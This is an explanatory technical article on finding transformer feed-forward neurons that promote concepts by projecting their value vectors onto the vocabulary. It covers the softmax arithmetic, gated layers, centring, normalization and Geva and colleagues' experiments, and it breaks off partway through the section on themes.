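# Finding feed-forward neurons that promote a concept by projecting their output vectors onto the vocabulary

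## How a feed-forward layer contributes to the next token

Vocabulary projection is a method for reading part of a language model's weights as words. Transformers, the usual kind of language model, contain tens or hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, and each active neuron adds one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state. Multiplying that list by the matrix the model uses to score possible output words gives a score for every word. The top words often have something in common. For example, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found a neuron in GPT-2 whose top words included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a trained network's computations from its weights and internal activity.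 Its main practical use is finding neurons that push a model towards a concept, since a researcher can rank all the neurons by these scores without running the model on any text.

### From text to a prediction

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

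Inside the model, each token position has its own vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is 768 in the smallest GPT-2. The vector starts as a learned representation of the token at that position and then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts compute a new vector from the current one and add it to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. So whatever layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 12, unless a layer in between adds a vector that cancels it.

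After the last layer the model turns the residual stream into a prediction with the output vocabulary matrix. This matrix has one row of *d* numbers for each token, the token's unembedding vector. The model takes the dot product of each row with the final state, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The number that comes out for a token is its logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

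probability of token *w* = exp(logit of *w*) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a layer adds 2 to the last logit, the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first two tokens become less likely even though their logits stay the same, because the probabilities must sum to one.

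Multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition, and this is what makes the method possible. If *x* is the residual stream, *o* the vector that a layer adds and *E* the output vocabulary matrix, then

*E*(*x* + *o*) = *Ex* + *Eo*

so the logits are also a sum, with a separate term for everything that any layer has added. One complication is that GPT-2 and most later models rescale the residual stream before the final multiplication, a step known as layer normalization. The formulas here leave it out, as Geva and colleagues do. Elhage and colleagues justify the omission by folding the step into the neighbouring weights, which works except for a scaling factor that changes from one input to the next.

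### Coefficients and value vectors

Feed-forward layers contain most of a transformer's weights. Each one typically has about 8*d*² parameters, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension, compared with 4*d*² for the attention part of the same layer, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). In the smallest GPT-2, that is about 4.7 million compared with 2.4 million in each of the 12 layers.

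The original design has two matrices with a simple function between them. Leaving out constant bias terms, Geva and colleagues write it as

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

Both *K* and *V* have *d*ₘ rows of *d* numbers each, and *d*ₘ is usually four times *d*, so 3,072 in the smallest GPT-2. The calculation starts with the dot product of *x* and every row of *K*, which yields 3,072 separate numbers. The activation function *f* then acts on each number by itself. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero; GPT-2 uses a smoother relative called GELU, which lets slightly negative values through. The results are the coefficients. Finally the layer multiplies each row of *V* by its coefficient and adds up the products:

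FF(*x*) = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … , where *m*ᵢ = *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ)

A neuron is one term of this sum. It consists of a key vector *k*ᵢ, a value vector *v*ᵢ and the coefficient *m*ᵢ that links them. Both vectors stay fixed after training, so only the coefficient depends on the text.

In a toy layer with *d* = 2 and three neurons, suppose the residual stream is (1, 2) and the key vectors are (1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). The dot products are 1, −2 and 3, and ReLU turns them into coefficients of 1, 0 and 3. If the value vectors are (0.5, 0), (4, 4) and (0, −1), the layer's output is (0.5, −3) and the residual stream becomes (1.5, −1). The second neuron has the longest value vector but adds nothing, because its coefficient is zero. On another input it could dominate the output, but it would still add only a multiple of (4, 4). The value vector therefore shows what a neuron adds when it is active,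 but not which inputs activate it.

### Why the vectors are called keys and values

The terms come from an older type of network. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar et al., 2015) introduced a model that answers questions about short stories, such as where an apple is after Sam picks it up, walks into the bedroom and drops it. The model stores each sentence as a pair of vectors. It takes the dot product of the question's vector with the first vector in each pair, applies softmax to get weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to sum the second vectors. The sentence that best matches the question contributes most to the answer. All the memories come from the input, so they change with each story.

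Four years later, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* that a feed-forward layer performs the same lookup over a fixed set of learned vectors if softmax replaces ReLU and the biases are removed. The first matrix then supplies the keys and the second supplies the values. Based on this, they removed the transformer's feed-forward layers and gave its attention layers extra key-value pairs that stay the same for every input. The new model performed about as well as ordinary transformers on standard language-modelling tests.

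Geva and colleagues acknowledge both works and apply the idea to an ordinary transformer, studying what its memories contain without changing its architecture. The only mathematical difference they list between the feed-forward layer and the 2015 memory is that the feed-forward layer has no softmax. Softmax weights sum to one, so a strong match leaves less weight for the others, whereas feed-forward coefficients do not constrain one another and a layer can add hundreds of value vectors at once. They conjectured that a key vector matches a pattern in the preceding text and that its value vector represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. In their example, a key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the corresponding value vector puts most of its probability on "while".

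Describing the layer as a "memory" with one key and one value per neuron is an interpretation of the arithmetic. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival interpretation, common in research on editing a model's factual knowledge, which treats the whole set of coefficients as one key and the second matrix as a map from that key to one value. A layer then has infinitely many possible keys instead of a few thousand. The equations are equally consistent with both interpretations, but vocabulary projection depends on the per-neuron one because it takes value vectors one at a time.

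Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are sensible units of analysis. The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder, an additional network trained to re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of unit on the same benchmarks. One test trains simple classifiers on the units' activity to detect properties of a text such as sentiment. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.876 with the model's own neurons and 0.879 with autoencoder features; in Gemma-2-2B, they reached 0.827 and 0.846. These results give some support for working with neurons directly, but a Llama model with random, untrained weights scored 0.837 on the same test, so most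 of the accuracy does not depend on anything the model has learned. The test also measures when neurons are active, so it provides little evidence about which tokens their value vectors favour.

### Gated layers in current models

Llama, Gemma and most other recent models use a feed-forward layer with three matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out several versions of this gated design. A neuron now has two input vectors, and its coefficient is the product of two numbers:

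*m*ᵢ = Swish(*w*_gate · *x*) × (*w*_in · *x*)

Swish multiplies a number by its sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1. Large positive numbers stay nearly unchanged, large negative ones become close to zero, and mildly negative ones stay mildly negative, never falling below about −0.28. A gated feed-forward layer is called SwiGLU if it uses Swish and GEGLU if it uses GELU.

To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, so that three matrices had as many parameters as two had before. After full training, the log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 for the ReLU layer, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. Shazeer offers no explanation and credits the result to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families as adopters of SwiGLU,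 while Gemma uses GEGLU. The same reduction to two-thirds explains why Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers, four times that is 16,384, and two-thirds of 16,384 is about 10,923, which is rounded up to the next multiple of 256.

Gating changes how the coefficients are computed, but the layer's output is still a sum of coefficients times value vectors, so vocabulary projection still applies. ReLU coefficients are never negative and GELU coefficients are only slightly negative at most, but Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron's coefficient can be strongly negative. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the other dot product is −2, the coefficient is about −5.7, so the layer subtracts the value vector and lowers the logits of the tokens that vector favours.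 They also note that reversing the signs of both *w*_in and the value vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of a gated neuron's value vector means little until one knows which sign its coefficient usually takes.

### Matrix names and shapes

The names of these matrices vary between papers and code. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses names that are now common in interpretability work, where "MLP" is another term for the feed-forward layer. The names in code come from TransformerLens' *gated_mlp module*, a documentation page for a software library that gives access to models' internals, and PyTorch's *FeedForward*, which documents the Llama 2 layer.

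| What the matrix holds | Geva and colleagues (2022) | Current interpretability papers | Llama-type code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights that go through the activation function | `W_K` | `W_gate` | `gate_proj` |
| Input weights that multiply the result | none | `W_in` | `up_proj` |
| Value vectors (the output matrix) | `W_V` | `W_out` | `down_proj` |

Models without a gate have a single input matrix, usually called `W_in` or `W_up`, and apply the activation function to its output. Unlike the table, Ye and colleagues use "gating matrix" for the weights that skip the activation function. The most misleading name is `W_V`, because Elhage and colleagues, and much code, use `W_K` and `W_V` for attention matrices. Projecting the attention `W_V` by mistake would give no information about feed-forward neurons.

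Papers also differ on whether the value vectors are the rows or the columns of the output matrix. Geva and colleagues state that `W_V` has *d*ₘ rows and *d* columns, but call the value vectors its columns. With GPT-2's dimensions, the matrix would be 3,072 by 768, and a column would have 3,072 entries, too many to add to a residual stream of 768. The value vectors of a matrix with that shape are its rows. "Columns" fits the 2019 formula of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, where the output matrix stands to the left of the coefficients, and the notation of Avrahamy and colleagues, who define `W_out` as *d* by *d*ₘ. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, gives `W_out` the shape *d*ₘ by *d* and correctly takes rows. A value vector has as many entries as the residual stream, so checking the length is safer than relying on the word "row" or "column".

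### Two ways to use the scores

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 value vectors, and Llama-2-7B has 32 × 11,008 = 352,256. That is too many token lists to read by hand, but a computer can score every value vector against every token. For the small GPT-2, this produces about 1.85 billion scores, which form a table with a row for each value vector and a column for each token.

Sorting a row of the table lists the tokens that one neuron's value vector favours most, which is how researchers attach a theme to a neuron they have already picked out. Sorting a column ranks all the neurons in the model by how strongly their value vectors favour one token. LM-Debugger, an inspection tool from 2022, offers a simple form of this second search. According to Benz and colleagues, it indexes the top tokens of every value vector and lets the user look up vectors by keyword.

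## What the dot product between a value vector and a token measures

A neuron with coefficient *m* and value vector *v* changes the residual stream from *x* to *x* + *mv*. If *e*_w is the unembedding vector of token *w*, the token's logit before the change is *e*_w · *x*. Afterwards it is

*e*_w · (*x* + *mv*) = *e*_w · *x* + *m*(*e*_w · *v*)

Softmax takes the exponential of this logit, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

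exp(*e*_w · *x* + *m*(*e*_w · *v*)) = exp(*e*_w · *x*) × exp(*m*(*e*_w · *v*))

Softmax exponentiates the dot product of the token's embedding *e*_w with the state to get the token's unnormalised weight, then divides by the total over all tokens. Adding the value vector *v*, scaled by its coefficient *m*, to the state therefore multiplies the unnormalised weight by exp(*m*(*e*_w · *v*)).

Geva and colleagues derived this formula in 2022 and split the exponent into two factors. The first is the dot product *e*_w · *v*, called the static score, which is the same for every input. The second is the coefficient *m*, which varies with the input but is the same for every token. Their product, the effective score, is the amount the neuron adds to the token's logit, so the static score is the amount added per unit of coefficient. If a value vector has a static score of 0.5 for "coffee" and the coefficient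 on a text is 4, the effective score is 2 and the weight of "coffee" grows by a factor of about 7.4. On a text where the coefficient is 0.2, the factor is only about 1.1.

Geva and colleagues apply the output vocabulary matrix to the residual stream at any layer, as if that layer were the last. For a neuron in an early layer, the formula gives its direct effect on the logits but not its effect through later layers.

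### When a positive score lowers a probability

Yu and Ananiadou (2023) showed in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that a token's probability after a neuron fires depends on every token's score. This corrected Geva and colleagues' conclusion that a positive effective score raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Geva and colleagues' derivation describes the softmax total as constant, and *Sharing Matters* (2024), a study of neurons across languages and tasks, repeats that description. The total is the same for every token on one input, so it drops out of a comparison between two tokens, but it changes when the neuron fires because the neuron alters the weights of all the tokens at once.

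The exact condition takes one more step. Write *s*_w for the static score of token *w*, *p*(*w*) for its probability before the neuron acts and *Z* for the softmax total at that point. The token's old weight is *p*(*w*) × *Z*, and its new weight is *p*(*w*) × *Z* × exp(*ms*_w). Dividing by the new total cancels *Z* and leaves

new *p*(*w*) = *p*(*w*) × exp(*ms*_w) / *A*

where *A* is the sum of *p*(*u*) × exp(*ms*_u) over all tokens *u*. In other words, *A* is the average growth factor, weighted by the current probabilities. The token's probability rises only if its own growth factor is above that average:

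*ms*_w > log *A*

Suppose the text so far is "a cup of", the vocabulary has three tokens and the neuron's coefficient is 1.

| Token | Probability before | Static score | Growth factor | Probability × factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 2 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.59 |
| milk | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The numbers in the fifth column add up to *A* = 3.78, and log *A* is 1.33. "Tea" has a positive score of 1, but this is less than 1.33, so its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.36. Its weight grows by a factor of 2.72, while the total weight grows by a factor of 3.78.

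How the probability of "tea" changes depends on the text. If "coffee" starts at 0.05 and "milk" at 0.45, log *A* is only 0.78, and the same neuron with the same coefficient raises "tea" from 0.50 to 0.62. A token's probability can also rise when its score is negative. If the tokens start at their original probabilities and the scores are −1 for "tea" and −3 for the other two, "tea" rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

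When the coefficient is positive, the token with the highest score always gains probability and the token with the lowest always loses it, whatever the current probabilities are, unless all the scores are equal. This is because the average score lies between the highest and the lowest. It supports reading a value vector by its top tokens. Yu and Ananiadou similarly argue that in real vocabularies, which often have more than 30,000 tokens, the few tokens with the largest scores are likely to gain. The exception is when most of the probability is already on the neuron's theme. For example, if it is already on drinks, a neuron that favours drinks mainly moves probability from one drink to another.

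The neuron multiplies the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by exactly exp(*m*(*s*_a − *s*_b)), since *A* cancels. In the table, "tea" was 2.5 times as likely as "milk" before the neuron acted and 6.8 times as likely afterwards, an increase by a factor of 2.72. For a given *m*, the difference between two static scores therefore determines exactly how the tokens' relative odds change, but a single score does not determine whether a token's probability goes up or down.

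For a given text, Yu and Ananiadou recommend measuring the neuron's effect on the token's log probability, which in the notation above is *ms*_w − log *A*. For "tea" it is 1 − 1.33 = −0.33. They compared this measure with seven others on questions whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence and each measure, they found the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons, set those neurons' parameters to zero and reran the model. If the measure is good, removing these neurons makes the correct answer much less likely. The table gives the average probability of the correct token for six of the eight measures.

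| Measure used to choose ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Length of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of the coefficient | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Coefficient × length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| 1 / rank of the correct token in the value vector's list | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Coefficient × 1 / rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |

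Rank uses only static scores. In Llama-7B it achieves a drop of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 8.5 when combined with the coefficient and 12.3 for the increase in log probability. The coefficient alone doesn't help, presumably because many strongly active neurons promote tokens other than the answer. Static scores therefore help identify which neurons matter for a token, but the coefficient and the current state add a great deal on any particular text.

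### Centring the unembedding vectors

If a neuron adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change, because every exponentiated logit is multiplied by the same factor. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. A vector with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 changes them to 0.20, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.53. Adding three to every score, which makes them 6, 4, 4 and 4, gives the same result.

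Raw static scores contain a constant of this kind. Let *μ* be the average of all the unembedding vectors. Each score then splits into

*e*_w · *v* = (*e*_w − *μ*) · *v* + *μ* · *v*

and the last term is the same for every token. Centring means replacing *e*_w with *e*_w − *μ*, which removes that term. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, list the consequences: the average logit becomes zero, while the spread of the logits and all the probabilities stay the same.

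The average is usually far enough from zero to matter. According to Stollenwerk and colleagues, earlier research found that a model's token vectors spread almost evenly around a centre that lies away from the origin. They attribute this shift to Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights during training, which scales each adjustment using a running average of squared gradients.

Centring doesn't change the order of tokens in a single neuron's list, since it subtracts the same number from each score. But it can change the order of neurons for a single token, because *μ* · *v* differs between neurons. Suppose neuron A has a score of 5 for "coffee" and an average score of 4.5 over the vocabulary, while neuron B has a score of 2 and an average of 0. Raw scores rank A first. After centring, A has 0.5 and B has 2, so B ranks first. This order is more useful because A raises nearly all logits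 together, and most of that effect cancels in the softmax. The average score can also be used to filter out neurons like A.

The TransformerLens library has an option for this, `center_unembed`. Its *HookedTransformer* documentation page gives the same reason for using it: components that add something to every logit can otherwise mislead a researcher.

The cancellation is not exact in every model. Gemma 2 puts each logit *l* through a step called soft-capping before softmax, which Stollenwerk and colleagues give as

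*l* → *c* × tanh(*l*/*c*), with a default *c* of 30

The function tanh flattens for large inputs, so the cap squeezes large logits together. Logits of −1 and 1 stay almost exactly 2 apart, but logits of 28 and 30 end up only 0.88 apart. Adding a constant to all the logits therefore changes the probabilities, and an effective score of 2 no longer raises the logit that softmax receives by 2. Soft-capping keeps the logits in the same order, so centred scores remain a reasonable way to compare neurons in Gemma 2, but the multiplication formula becomes an approximation.

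### The final normalization

The formulas so far leave out the layer normalization that GPT-2 applies to the final state. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, write it as

LN(*x*) = *γ* ⊙ (*x* − mean(*x*)) / std(*x*) + *β*

Layer normalization subtracts the average of the state's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain, stored in *γ* (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication), and adds a learned bias *β*. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

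Subtraction and the gain are both linear, so it is still possible to separate out one neuron's contribution to the logit of token *w*:

*m* × (*γ* ⊙ *e*_w) · (*v* − mean(*v*)) / std(*x*)

Here *x* is the complete final state, including *mv*. The bias does not appear because it adds the same amount to a token's logit whether or not the neuron fires. With RMSNorm, the value vector stays as it is and the root mean square replaces the standard deviation.

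The gain can change which neurons rank highest. For example, if a token's unembedding vector is (1, 1), the value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) score 2 and 1 without the gain. With a gain of (1, 5), the unembedding vector becomes (1, 5) and the scores become 2 and 5, which reverses their ranking. A score that describes the logits therefore has to include the gain, multiplied into either the value vectors or the unembedding vectors, but not both, since that would count it twice.

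At a given position in a text, the model divides every neuron's contribution to every logit by the same number. This leaves the ranking of neurons unchanged but determines how large their effects are. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured an average length of about 42,900 for the 4,608-entry residual stream after the last layer of Gemma 2 27B. This gives a root mean square, and so a divisor, of roughly 630. At that divisor, a neuron whose coefficient times dot product is 630 adds only about 1 to the logit before soft-capping. The divisor varies between inputs, so no fixed factor converts a static score into a change in the logit.

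The divisor also depends slightly on the neuron. A neuron that adds a very long vector makes the whole state longer, which increases the divisor and shrinks the contributions of other parts of the model. The formula for a single neuron's contribution is exact once the final state is known, but using it to predict the effect of switching the neuron off assumes that the divisor does not change.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) leaves out normalization on the grounds that it changes only the size of an update, not its direction. This is true of the division step, but subtracting the mean and multiplying by a gain with unequal entries can both change the direction.

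Geva and colleagues tested the effect of omitting layer normalization in GPT-2. For every value vector, they compared the top 30 tokens from a direct projection with the top 30 after applying layer normalization to the vector. The overlap, measured as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two, averaged 64.5%, or about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. For random vectors, it was about 0%. They concluded that both methods reveal the same concepts.

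The average overlap of 64.5% is good evidence that a neuron's theme survives layer normalization, but a particular token's rank could still change a lot. The experiment is weaker evidence about rankings of neurons. Applying layer normalization to a value vector alone divides it by its own standard deviation, which erases the differences in length between neurons' vectors. It also adds the whole bias to each vector, whereas the model adds the bias only once, to the complete state. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the gain.

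Hollowell found that normalization made the token lists worse in one case. The study used 171 emotion vectors. Each was Gemma 2 27B's average internal state on stories about one emotion, minus the average over all the emotions. Without normalization, the top token for the "guilty" vector was "guilt". With it, "guilt" dropped out of the top five, and the lists for "afraid" and "surprised" began with unrelated word fragments. The gains in Gemma's final normalization reach about 82, and Hollowell argues that a complete state varies enough to limit the effect of such large gains, while a difference between averages does not.

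Emotion vectors are not value vectors, but the result shows that which calculation is better depends on the purpose. The model multiplies every part of the final state by the gain, so leaving out the gain gives the wrong contribution to the logits, even if the resulting list is easier to read. The direct projection may still work better for guessing what a middle-layer vector represents, since later layers process the vector before it reaches the final normalization.

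Hollowell also warns about two implementation details. TransformerLens folds the gain into the output vocabulary matrix by default, so a projection that seems to leave out the gain already includes it. Gemma 2 stores each gain as its difference from 1, so a stored value of 0 means a gain of 1.

### Negative coefficients

A negative coefficient reverses a value vector's ranking of tokens. If the neuron in the "cup of" example has a coefficient of −1 instead of 1, the growth factors become 0.37 for "tea", 0.14 for "coffee" and 1 for "milk". The probability of "milk", which has the lowest static score, rises from 0.20 to 0.47, while that of "coffee", which has the highest, falls from 0.30 to 0.10. "Tea", whose score is in between, falls from 0.50 to 0.43. It also loses probability when the coefficient is 1.

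How much a value vector's lowest-scoring tokens matter depends on the activation function. In GPT-2, which uses GELU, no coefficient falls below about −0.17, so a static score of −10 can add at most about 1.7 to a logit before normalization. Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative coefficients sometimes rank among the ten largest contributors to a GPT-2 layer's output, measured by the coefficient's absolute size times the value vector's length. They suggest that the ability to reverse a value vector's scores may be one reason for GELU's success. Still, for most purposes, the highest-scoring tokens are the ones that matter in such a model.

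In a gated layer, where coefficients can be strongly negative, the sign depends on both of the neuron's input dot products. Gerstner and Schütze work through the possible combinations. With Swish, some example values are:

| Gate dot product | Other dot product | Coefficient | Tokens that gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Highest-scoring |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Lowest-scoring |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | Lowest-scoring, weakly |
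| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | Highest-scoring, weakly |
| −8 | 2 | −0.005 | Almost no effect |

The same neuron can fall into different rows because it can add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another. A search of a gated model for neurons that promote "coffee" should therefore include value vectors with strongly negative scores for "coffee" as well as strongly positive ones. To find out which of these neurons raise the logit, and when, a researcher has to run the model on text and record the sign of each coefficient.

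### Dot product or cosine similarity

The dot product combines the lengths of two vectors with the angle between them:

*e*_w · *v* = |*e*_w| × |*v*| × cos *θ*

Cosine similarity is cos *θ* alone. It equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because it ignores length, it can rank value vectors differently from the dot product.

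Suppose "coffee" has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "tea" has (0, 1). Neuron A has the value vector (3, 4), with length 5, and neuron B has (2, 0), with length 2.

| | Dot product with "coffee" | Cosine with "coffee" | Dot product with "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The dot product ranks A first for "coffee", and cosine similarity ranks B first. Per unit of coefficient, A adds more than B to the logit of "coffee", but it adds even more to the logit of "tea" than to that of "coffee". If these are the only two tokens and start out equally likely, A with a coefficient of 1 lowers the probability of "coffee" from 0.50 to 0.27, while B raises it to 0.88.

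Cosine similarity is more informative here because it measures how closely the value vector's direction matches the token's. But it can also rank neurons highly when they have little effect. A value vector of (0.001, 0) has a perfect cosine similarity with "coffee" but would need a coefficient of 1,000 to add 1 to the token's logit.

The length of a value vector is also unreliable by itself, because it can change without changing the neuron's output. In a gated layer, halving *w*_in, the input vector that skips the activation function, halves the neuron's coefficient on every input. Doubling the value vector then restores the original output, but it also doubles the vector's dot product with every token. The same is true of a ReLU neuron if its key vector and any input bias are halved. So a high dot product may belong to a neuron whose coefficients tend to be small.

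This rescaling changes neither the cosine similarity nor the dot product multiplied by the coefficient. The latter is the natural way to estimate how much a neuron contributes on real text. When only the weights are available, a researcher can compute both the dot product and the cosine similarity, and a large disagreement between them suggests that length is driving the result. For both measures, the unembedding vector should include the gain and be centred. Without centring, a value vector that points towards the average token will seem similar to many tokens at once.

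### Differences in length between tokens

Unembedding vectors also vary in length, which affects comparisons between tokens. If two tokens' unembedding vectors make the same angle with a value vector but one is twice as long, that token's score is twice as far from zero. Tokens with long unembedding vectors therefore tend to be overrepresented at both ends of a neuron's list. Length doesn't affect a ranking of neurons by their scores for a single token, because |*e*_w| multiplies every neuron's score equally.

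In the smallest GPT-2, many tokens with long unembedding vectors are rare. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the length of each unembedding vector and its dot product with the final bias *β*. This dot product is the part of the token's logit that is the same for every input. It tended to be more negative for longer vectors, which lowers those tokens' logits whatever the text. Many of these tokens were uncommon, including "glitch tokens" such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which appear so seldom in training data that the model learns poor vectors for them. Some glitch tokens had short vectors, so length is only a rough guide to rarity.

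A high score for a rare token reflects a large effect on its logit. But if the token's probability is one in a hundred million, even a twentyfold increase only raises it to one in five million. The top of a neuron's list can therefore contain tokens the model would almost never produce.

One remedy is to divide each unembedding vector by its length. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this on attention heads by measuring how strongly each token's vector overlaps with the directions a head uses. Without the division, longer unembedding vectors tended to have larger overlaps, with an average correlation of 0.61 for centred vectors. With the division, the correlation was −0.15. They did not test feed-forward neurons, but the first correlation arises because longer vectors give larger dot products, which is also true for those neurons.

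The order of centring and division matters because the term *μ* · *v* is the same for every token only before the division. Dividing first turns it into *μ* · *v* / |*e*_w|, which is larger for tokens with short vectors and so no longer cancels. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore centre the vectors before dividing.

Scores adjusted in this way are better for comparing tokens by direction, but they no longer give the change in the logit, because the model uses the original lengths. The adjustment is most useful for combining several tokens into one target, such as averaging the vectors of "coffee", "tea" and "soda" to find neurons that promote drinks. In a plain average, the token with the longest vector influences the ranking most. Centring the vectors and scaling them to equal length before averaging gives each drink the same weight.

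## What Geva and colleagues tested and found

Two papers provide most of the evidence that a value vector's highest-scoring tokens often have something in common. Scoring every token does not guarantee this. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva and colleagues compared each value vector's top token with the text that activates the neuron most. In 2022, they had graduate students look for themes in the top 30 tokens, and measured whether neurons shape a prediction mainly by raising some tokens' scores or by lowering others'.

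### Agreement with the next word

The 2021 experiments used a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words and 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 65,536 neurons in total. For every neuron, Geva and colleagues searched the training text for the beginning of a sentence that gave the highest coefficient, which they call the top trigger example. The training text also contains the word that came next. If a value vector represents likely continuations, its top token should often be that word.

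The agreement rate was almost zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose quickly from layer 11 and reached 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A word picked at random from the vocabulary would match only 0.0004% of the time. In the upper layers, the next word also tended to rank higher in the value vector's full ranking.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some words are very common. "The" makes up around 5% of English text, so a value vector with "the" at the top would match the next word in about one ordinary passage in 20. A stricter control would pair each value vector with the trigger example of a different neuron in the same layer and measure how far the agreement falls. Without that control, the 3.5% agreement shows that upper-layer value vectors carry information about the next word, but the paper can't establish how much of that information is specific to the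 neuron.

The value vectors with the clearest favourites did better. Geva and colleagues applied softmax to each value vector's scores and selected the 100 vectors that gave the highest probability to a single token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For each one they then collected the 50 passages with the highest coefficients. In 46 of the 100 cases, at least one passage continued with the value vector's top token. Their examples range from almost perfect agreement to two passages in 50:

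| Top token | Layer | Share of the 50 passages that continue with it | End of one such passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| part | 15 | 92% | "owing in large" |
| line | 16 | 84% | "one ship of the" |
| each | 15 | 68% | "bees and wasps resemble" |
| played | 16 | 16% | an opening bracket after a film role |
| jail | 12 | 4% | "twenty days in" |
| extratropical | 13 | 4% | "large scale storms such as" |

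Word frequency cannot easily explain the first three rows. But one match in 50 is a lenient standard, because a word that makes up 5% of ordinary text would appear at least once among 50 random continuations about 92% of the time. Although the 100 vectors were the most confident in the model, 54 of them had no match.

A single value vector rarely determines the layer's top token, even when its own top token is a good guess. On 4,000 passages from held-out text, typically 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active. In every layer, the summed output's top token matched no individual neuron's top token in at least 68% of the passages. When one did match, the token was often a very common word such as "the" or "of", or the passage was shorter than five tokens.

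### Themes in the top 30 tokens

In 2022, Geva and colleagues tested whether a value vector's top tokens belong together, a looser test than the earlier one of whether the top token is the right next word. They sampled ten value vectors per layer from two models. The 16-layer Wikipedia model, which they call WikiLM, gave 160 vectors, and the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, gave 120. For each vector, a graduate student in language processing read the 30 highest-scoring tokens and looked for patterns that covered at least four of them. The student described each pattern and labelled it semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. WikiLM had a third label for names, because names fill much of its vocabulary. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average.

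Some lists were easy to interpret. One GPT-2 vector promoted "which", "whose", "whom", "where" and "who", and another promoted "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours". A WikiLM vector promoted "largely", "rapidly", "effectively", "previously" and "normally".

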